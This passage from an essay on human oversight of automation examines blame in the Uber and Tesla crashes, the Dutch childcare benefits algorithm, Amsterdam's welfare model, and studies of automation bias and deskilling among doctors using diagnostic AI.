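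One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. French investigators blamed several factors, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the failure is officially the pilot's.

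Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported the accidents nearly two years later. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to take the blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when the machine has done what its designers intended.

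The Tempe crash had both features. Television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the driver. Uber had also designed the car not to brake in that situation.

Vasquez could see the road, had working brakes, and had been trained to expect jaywalkers, so she seems to have had both the causal power and the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. She also had enough time to act, though barely. It would therefore be wrong to treat her as a mere scapegoat. The crumple zone still fits what happened to the rest of the blame, because a person who deserves some blame can also absorb a share that belongs to someone else.

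### Why watching a machine is hard

The remaining question about Vasquez is whether anyone would have had the self-control to do her job properly for long. Bainbridge addressed this problem decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts the designers don't know how to automate. The person has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

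Watching sounds easy, but even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, and found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (Something similar can happen to programmers who approve one request after another from a coding agent.)

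Taking over is even harder. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who has spent months watching may have become a beginner again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal work. Understanding the situation also takes time, and Vasquez had about one second after she looked up. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

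The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Loss of skill, or deskilling, is now a concern about doctors who use diagnostic AI. Elish notes that it may be the main reason the Air France pilots couldn't recover from their stall.

Vasquez wasn't paying attention in Tempe, a lapse the NTSB calls automation complacency, which is a form of automation bias. The agency ruled out inexperience as a factor. The half-hour limit doesn't explain her behaviour very well. Her attention hadn't worn out during the trip, because the show was already streaming before the car reached a public road. A better guess is that she had learned from dozens of earlier trips that she could get away with not paying attention.

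Bainbridge argued that machines that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, not better operators. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the machine. Uber's car already had an automatic response fitted, but the company relied on a person instead.

### Measuring the overseer's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to quantify an overseer's causal responsibility, or how much the overseer contributes to the outcome. They point out that an overseer's role responsibility can be much larger than their causal responsibility. An overseer may lack the authority to act, or have it but be unable to judge what the machine is doing. Even a well-informed overseer may make little difference if chance or the machine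 determines most outcomes.

Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while a certain event has an entropy of zero. The overseer's share is the uncertainty left in the outcome once one knows the automation's input, divided by the outcome's total uncertainty. If a machine gives yes-or-no advice and a person then acts, this is

share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

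where X is the person's action, Y is the machine's advice and H stands for entropy.

Suppose that a scanner at an airport flags half of all bags for a search and clears the rest. The overseer departs from its advice in 10% of cases, equally often in each direction. The two outcomes, searching a bag or letting it through, are then equally likely, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Someone who knows the scanner's advice can predict her action with 90% confidence. The uncertainty left over is

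0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

so her share is about 0.47. If she departs from the advice in only 1% of cases, her share drops to about 0.08, even though she makes the final decision on every bag.

The measure's weakness as a guide to good oversight is that it scores informed and random departures from the advice alike. An overseer who overruled the scanner on one bag in ten at random would get the same 0.47 as one who overruled it that often because they had spotted its mistakes. Someone who ignored the scanner and tossed a coin would get the maximum score of 1. Someone who always did the opposite of its advice would get 0, because the advice would still predict every action.

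It is also an average over many cases. Douer and Meyer intend it for comparing designs in advance, and it can't determine who caused a particular crash. For that, they discuss an older formula, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make a person's action decisive. In Tempe, N was zero for Vasquez, because timely braking would probably have prevented the crash with everything else unchanged. If Volvo's simulation is right, N was probably zero for whoever decided to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking too. Both would score 1, so one party's full causal responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

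Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared their measure of responsibility with how people behave and feel. In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with the help of systems that varied in quality. Theoretical responsibility was the share that a perfectly rational person would have if they knew exactly how good the system was. The researchers calculated measured responsibility from what participants did, and asked participants how much they thought they had contributed.

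The theoretical value correlated strongly with the other two, so people seem to have a reasonable sense of when they matter. The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a very good system. They relied on it less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than the theoretical value. This is a problem for anyone who wants overseers to have a large share of the responsibility, because a person who is much worse than the machine can often get that share only by overruling it when it is right.

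In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants left with only one possible action felt less responsible for the crash than the other participants did, but they didn't hold the developer any more responsible. In their minds, some of the responsibility had apparently disappeared, which is close to an accountability gap from the overseer's point of view.

Participants also held the AI about as responsible as its developer. Faas and colleagues worry that an overseer who sees the software as a moral agent may assume that its recommendations already account for moral considerations. They also question whether anyone should require human oversight when the safest design leaves the person nothing to decide. That seems a fair question about the drone, whose simulated AI never removed the right action, but in Tempe the software was wrong and a person could have seen that it was.

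### Dividing the blame in court

One reply is that the law can hold both the overseer and the company responsible. Civil courts can divide responsibility for a harm among several parties, and a Florida jury has done so in a case involving a car with automated driving features.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. On 1 August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla partly responsible and made it liable for $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company. According to the law firm WSHB, this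 was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible, and Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) relies on that finding in supporting Tesla. But the jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, so the verdict avoids the pattern Elish describes, in which blame falls only on the nearest person. Elish had written about Tesla before the trial, quoting Elon Musk's 2015 remark that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel and his warning that they must not. It seems right that a company should pay part of the damages if it encourages people to relax and then blames them for relaxing.

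Still, the case is only a partial answer to Tempe. A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty, and it can't assign part of the blame to a company that prosecutors haven't charged. Drivers remain easier to prosecute. Newsday reports that California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, after a crash on Autopilot killed two people. Civil courts can divide blame, but only if somebody sues and doesn't settle. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial, a jury might well have assigned Uber a larger share of the blame than Tesla got, because Uber chose the route, employed the driver and had a camera pointing at her.

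The Florida verdict may not last either. Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn it, but she refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. The next month, a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in a Florida legislative committee, though Electrek notes that its sponsor can file it again.

Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with its own brief of 9 July 2026 as the latest entry. The Chamber wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that product liability law shouldn't oblige carmakers to add non-standard features. The Washington Legal Foundation wants the court to strike out only the $200 million in punitive damages, which would leave Tesla partly responsible and owing about $43 million.

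## Dutch childcare benefits: officials who were not told why a family was flagged

Dutch officials who reviewed claims for childcare benefit received files that a computer model had marked as risky, with no explanation of what might be wrong. Many of the parents whom the tax authority then accused of fraud couldn't get an explanation either. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

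The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for high-income families to 96% for low-income ones. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents who received too much have to repay the excess. This makes honest mistakes likely and leaves the scheme open to abuse. From 2011, the benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, worked increasingly hard to catch fraud. Pressure to do so grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

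### From the score to the accusation

Much of what the public knows about the model comes from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, whose inspectors questioned staff and examined the office's systems. The office began using the model in 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and kept adding new ones. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it scored. The process went roughly like this:

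1. A parent applied for the benefit or reported a change, and software calculated a draft award.
2. Each month, the model scored every application between 0 and 1, using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery.
3. Officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores. (The office also said that, in principle, they checked everything above 0.8.) Low-scoring applications went through automatically.
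4. An official checked the details and could phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to a desk. Payment could stop in the meantime.
5. The official approved the claim, changed it or refused it.

The tax authority confirmed in writing that the official could not see which indicators had produced the score. Yet the official could label a parent a fraudster, however small the error, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The head of the benefits office told the inspectors that the model was meant to catch mistakes early, so that parents wouldn't have to repay large sums later.

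### What nationality did

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being one raised the score, though the head of the office said this was never enough by itself to produce a high score. People with both a Dutch and a foreign passport counted as Dutch. The office stopped using the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

Nationality has some bearing on a claim, since foreigners qualify only if they have a right to live in the country. But the model had no indicator for that right, so it treated being foreign as a warning sign in itself. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

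Officials also searched for suspects by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Amnesty International reports that some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

Figures from Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, allow a rough comparison between the software and the staff. In 2014, the odds that the model would select a parent of foreign descent were 8.4 times the odds for other parents. In cases handled by a special team that pursued organised fraud, the odds were 16 times as high. The team sometimes looked up risk scores for extra information, but it didn't use the model to choose its cases. These ratios don't separate the effect of foreign descent from that of related factors, such as income, but they suggest that selection by people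 was at least as lopsided as selection by the model. The gap was smaller across all kinds of checks. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the authority selected parents of foreign descent up to twice as often on average, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

### How much of the harm came from the model

The worst harm came after selection, from harsh rules and the way officials applied them. If a parent forgot to sign the childcare contract or paid their share of the cost late, the tax authority could claim back everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Poorer families tended to owe more because they had received more.

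If parents with the fraud label owed over €3,000, the authority assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. It used this threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Some families lost their homes, and others went bankrupt or broke up. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself, which gave it a reason to pursue people whether or not they were guilty.

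If the office had picked files at random and kept its rules, it would have accused fewer foreigners, but a missing signature would still have cost a family all the benefits it had received. If it had kept the model and softened the rules, a flagged parent might have sent in the signed contract and lost at most a few weeks' payment. Softening the rules would have prevented far more suffering, though it would have left the discrimination in place.

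At 100 applications a month, officials would have reviewed about 7,000 between 2013 and 2018, whereas the scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. The true number of reviews may have been higher because of the rule about scores above 0.8, but the model probably didn't select most of the victims. Amnesty International itself describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

### Who answered for it

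In 2017, the National Ombudsman called the benefits office's approach disproportionately harsh. That same year, the tax authority told the data protection authority that it didn't use nationality to select people for extra checks, a statement it corrected only in April 2019. A parliamentary committee investigated the affair in 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, published that December, found that for years parents had stood no chance of proving their innocence.

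The cabinet resigned a month later. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million as head of the tax authority, which in effect moved public money from one part of the state to another.

The government also promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, but in June 2026 the newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 recipients weren't victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for the real victims.

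Some claims are still open. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). On 3 December, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

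Most of the blame here went to the organisation that employed the overseers, whereas in Tempe it fell on the overseer. That seems right, because the state wrote the rules, ran the model and collected the money. But the cabinet's collective resignation didn't establish who decided what, and parents who are compensated still don't learn why the authority flagged them.

### Power without knowledge

In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the official had causal power, because they could approve the claim and release the payment, but lacked full epistemic access. The official could read the file and ask for documents, which was enough to find a missing signature, much as the guard in Wood and Rebera's example can look at the video.

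Officials were not told enough to judge the suspicion itself. If they had known that a score was high partly because the applicant was foreign, they could have discounted it. Without a reason, they knew only that something might be wrong, and people who search a complicated file for errors often find one. Officials who saw one file at a time would also have struggled to notice that the model favoured Dutch applicants, as the participants in the hiring experiment did with biased shortlists.

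Goetze argued for human decisions because a rejected applicant can ask a person for reasons. The Dutch parents dealt with people, but when they asked what was wrong with their claims, they often got no answer. Having an official make the decision did not ensure that anyone could explain it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers not to confuse the presence of a human with human judgement. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. A risk score without an explanation is an extreme case of a direct answer.

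But better explanations wouldn't have been enough. The pressure to recover money also undermined officials' intentions, which are another condition Sterz and colleagues set. An official who knew exactly why the model had flagged a family could still have taken away its benefits over a missing signature.

### Amsterdam tries to do better

A few years later, Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model for welfare claims. Guo and Geiger (2025) brought the project to international attention in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details.

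Staff in Amsterdam normally read each application and passed doubtful ones to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Smart Check took over the first step and left the investigation to people. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and select them with less bias than its staff did.

It used 15 features, none of them gender or ethnic background, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It carried out several impact assessments, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, whereas the tax authority had never assessed its model's risks to human rights. It also gave journalists the code when they asked. Before the model affected anybody, investigators checked its choices on about a year's worth of applications.

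That trial showed that the model was biased against foreigners, although whether it looked biased depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of every 100 flagged | 40 | 33 |

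Foreign applicants were more likely than Dutch applicants to face a pointless investigation, but among flagged applicants, the Dutch were more likely to have done nothing wrong. The city chose to equalise the risk of a pointless investigation, because it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which Western applicants had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants had not. This removed most of the gap in that risk, but widened the gap in how often flagged applicants had done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports points out that when groups actually differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, making a model fairer by one measure tends to make it less fair by another.

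From June to August 2023, the city ran the new version on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias was now in the opposite direction, with the model more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, and the model was hardly any better than the staff at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

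The extra investigations probably happened because the model overestimated how common wrongdoing was. More than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, while staff normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold could have fixed this. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

Amsterdam did better than the tax authority mainly because it counted its errors by group and was willing to stop using the software. No single investigator could have found the reversed bias, however well the software explained each case. Stopping didn't guarantee fairness, because the city's staff had also wrongly investigated women more often than men.

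### Who should be in the loop

The people who checked Smart Check were designers, investigators and journalists. De Zwart, a digital-rights advocate, thought no technical adjustment could remove the threat to welfare recipients' rights, while the city's de Koning saw the project as a step towards a fairer system, according to an extract of Guo and Geiger's article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Recipients tend to be sceptical. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which even offering a right to appeal raised their trust in welfare AI only slightly. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in designing such systems.

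Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for usually examining only whether the judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises sound judgement when using AI. Ji thinks it should also examine whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and change it. In Ji's view, being able to meet the system's criteria isn't enough, because someone else has already chosen them.

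In the Dutch case, parents often knew things that the official deciding on their benefits didn't, such as whether the nursery bill was paid and where the signed contract was, but the authority wouldn't tell them what it needed to know. European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but that right alone would have added little here, since a human was already intervening.

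Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends more on relationships between people than on one person's relationship with a machine. The relationships Banks lists are those among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. Professionals build expertise partly by asking each other for advice, which a confident-looking score may discourage. Professionals can also help developers choose data and monitor the model. On this view, benefits officials might have found the bias by comparing their files, or by asking the developers why so many foreigners were flagged.

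They might also have made things worse. The officials who talked about an "Antillean nest" worked together, and close colleagues can spread a prejudice as easily as correct one. This is a good reason to include Banks's third relationship, because the families were the people most likely to object.

But affected people may lack the information or time to oversee the system. Ji acknowledges that disadvantaged people often have fewer people to guide them and less experience of dealing with institutions. A parent with a job, small children and a sudden debt of €20,000 is badly placed to audit an algorithm, and can't detect a pattern across thousands of families from one file. Some applicants are also committing fraud, and they will protest their innocence too. An agency could also give parents 14 days to object and then blame them for staying silent, making them a new moral crumple zone.

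These are strong reasons not to make parents responsible for catching the system's errors, but weaker reasons to leave them out. An ombudsman or a parents' organisation could look for patterns and help design the process, while an individual parent needs to know only what seems to be wrong and how to correct it. For that to work, the authority would have to stop collecting the debt while it waits for the parent's reply, and give an official time to read the reply.

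## Doctors checking a diagnostic AI that is wrong

The Dutch officials received a risk score without knowing what it was based on. A doctor checking a diagnostic AI is usually better placed to judge its output, because she can examine the same scan and has trained for years to read such scans. Researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice to measure how often they accept a tool's mistakes.

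### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

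| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

The figures probably overstate the danger in a real clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that real systems make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how well they would have rated those 12 without one. Some of the effect may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced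 doctors' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert.

Later studies suggest that the kind of error matters. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan normal 23% of the time, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers called it normal 63% of the time either way. A false alarm points to a particular spot, which an expert can check and dismiss.

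When a diagnostic AI misses a cancer, it flags nothing for the doctor to check. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers typically caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when working alone, but only 39% when using the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that with the AI they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The study deliberately included many AI errors, and in a large Swedish trial AI-supported screening found more cancers overall. Still, these experienced readers relied on the AI when it flagged nothing, even though the cancer was in the image in front of them.

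### An AI that gets worse

These experiments tested whether doctors can spot single errors. A system can also deteriorate as a whole, for example because of a technical fault or because the patients no longer resemble those in its training data. An overseer then has to notice that a tool she had good reason to trust last month has become unreliable.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants. The researchers call them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents still working under supervision, and only 11 had more experience. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. They saw each recording drawn as a graph and could replay it as often as they liked.

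The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact they had set its recommendations by hand, so that it got worse with each block of ten recordings. In the last block they also paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors in ten recordings | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
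|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Above the AI, below unaided judgement |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Above the AI, below unaided judgement |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58%, below unaided judgement |

Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. Their unaided first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings can't easily explain why accuracy with the AI fell so far.

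In the first block, the participants did worse than they would have by accepting every recommendation. From the second block on, they corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but would have done better without the AI.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. This is odd, because participants rejected the AI's advice 58% of the time in the last block. Their rejection rate equals their accuracy, since the AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers. Most of them seem to have treated each rejection as a disagreement about one patient, without concluding that the system was broken.

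### Why judging first did not help

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. This should stop the advice from influencing their first impression, and it guarantees that they have at least looked at the case.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't help, though Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to. In the last block, final accuracy was 52% for participants who answered first and 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so each switch to agree with the AI replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

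The researchers' tentative explanation is that participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Those who answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers were as good as before.

That reaction is more sensible than it looks. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of recordings correctly, believes that the AI gets 96% right, and has no reason to think that they find the same recordings difficult. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

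- AI right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192
- Doctor right, AI wrong: 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032

On these numbers, the AI is right in six out of seven disagreements, so the doctor should usually accept its answer. Writing her own answer down first doesn't change the calculation. She needs to find out that the 96% figure is no longer true, and she can't learn that from one heart sound.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer may still have some value. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw an AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, as a second opinion should. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

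Schlicker and colleagues note several limits to their result. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, which a real doctor could have used to catch a mistake. The AI got worse quickly and always in the same order, so the order may have affected the results. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the bad advice in the last block from that of the mismatched graphs. Real faults may be subtler or intermittent, and real doctors are often tired and short of time, which would make mistakes harder to catch. Participants with more experience did no better, but there were only 11 experienced doctors, too few for a strong test. The researchers think cognitive forcing might work for other tasks, or with training in overseeing AI.

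Doctors may not notice that an AI is wrong even after seeing how their patients fare. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments on this by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues. Doctors treated imaginary patients for an invented disease, after an AI had wrongly sorted the patients into those highly sensitive to the treatment and those less so. In one experiment the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, yet the doctors judged it more effective in patients labelled "highly sensitive". They made the same mistake in the other experiment, where the treatment had no effect. Lay people had performed about the same in an earlier study.

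### Warning the doctor about a particular case

General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough protection either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases. They could choose whether to consult a chatbot's recommendations. Physicians who were given recommendations with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who were given sound ones. Because all the physicians had the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

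The same group then tested a more specific remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three. Some physicians, chosen at random, also saw two cues, or "nudges". One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed a rating of the recommendation for that case, averaged from three language models of different families, as a number and a red, amber or green light.

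Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The physicians with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be quite small.

The trial gave both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, because a red light marks the specific case that deserves a second look. Schlicker and colleagues had also told their participants how accurate the AI was in general, and they suspect that this made the participants trust it too much.

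However, researchers had planted the errors in this test, and the three checking models may be worse at catching mistakes that they would make themselves. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT about a rare disease, the physician will see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. She also has to oversee four models instead of one.

### Losing the skill to check

A doctor can check a diagnostic AI only while she can still do the task herself. Bainbridge worried that plant operators would lose their skills without practice, and a study from Poland raised the same concern about doctors.

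In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

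Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. That may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

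The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out.

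Another of the study's figures gives reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations *with* the AI, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse. A simpler explanation would be that there were fewer adenomas to find that winter.

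Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The share of examinations in which inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among experienced doctors, the share changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. Neither group's final rate was significantly different from its starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

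The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested them after the AI had been removed, so doctors may lose some skill while they use AI and regain it afterwards. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did few examinations in the last phase. The experienced ones got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Deskilling in colonoscopy is a reasonable worry, but there is not yet much evidence for it.

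### Who can see the system failing

If the Polish doctors really did get worse, they would not have noticed. Each did about 34 examinations without AI in the second period, so a fall of six percentage points would mean finding adenomas in about two fewer patients over three months.

Faults in the software can be just as hard for doctors to notice while treating patients. A cardiologist learns to recognise a murmur through training and practice, but that knowledge isn't enough to find out that a program has begun to miss murmurs. Doing so takes records from many patients with confirmed diagnoses.

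Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Staff could see that many alerts were false, but they got no alert for the cases the model missed.

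Sometimes only the provider is in a position to know about a problem. In another of Sánchez's examples, a program that selected patients for extra care used their past medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program overlooked many Black patients. It predicted costs accurately, so a doctor could have discovered the problem only by asking what it had been built to predict. In a simulation, switching to a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

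Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and providers share accountability with doctors, since they can monitor a system across many patients. According to Sánchez, a doctor may currently be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows bad advice from an AI, and for ignoring available information if she rejects good advice. The body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first cases in which AI may have played a part.

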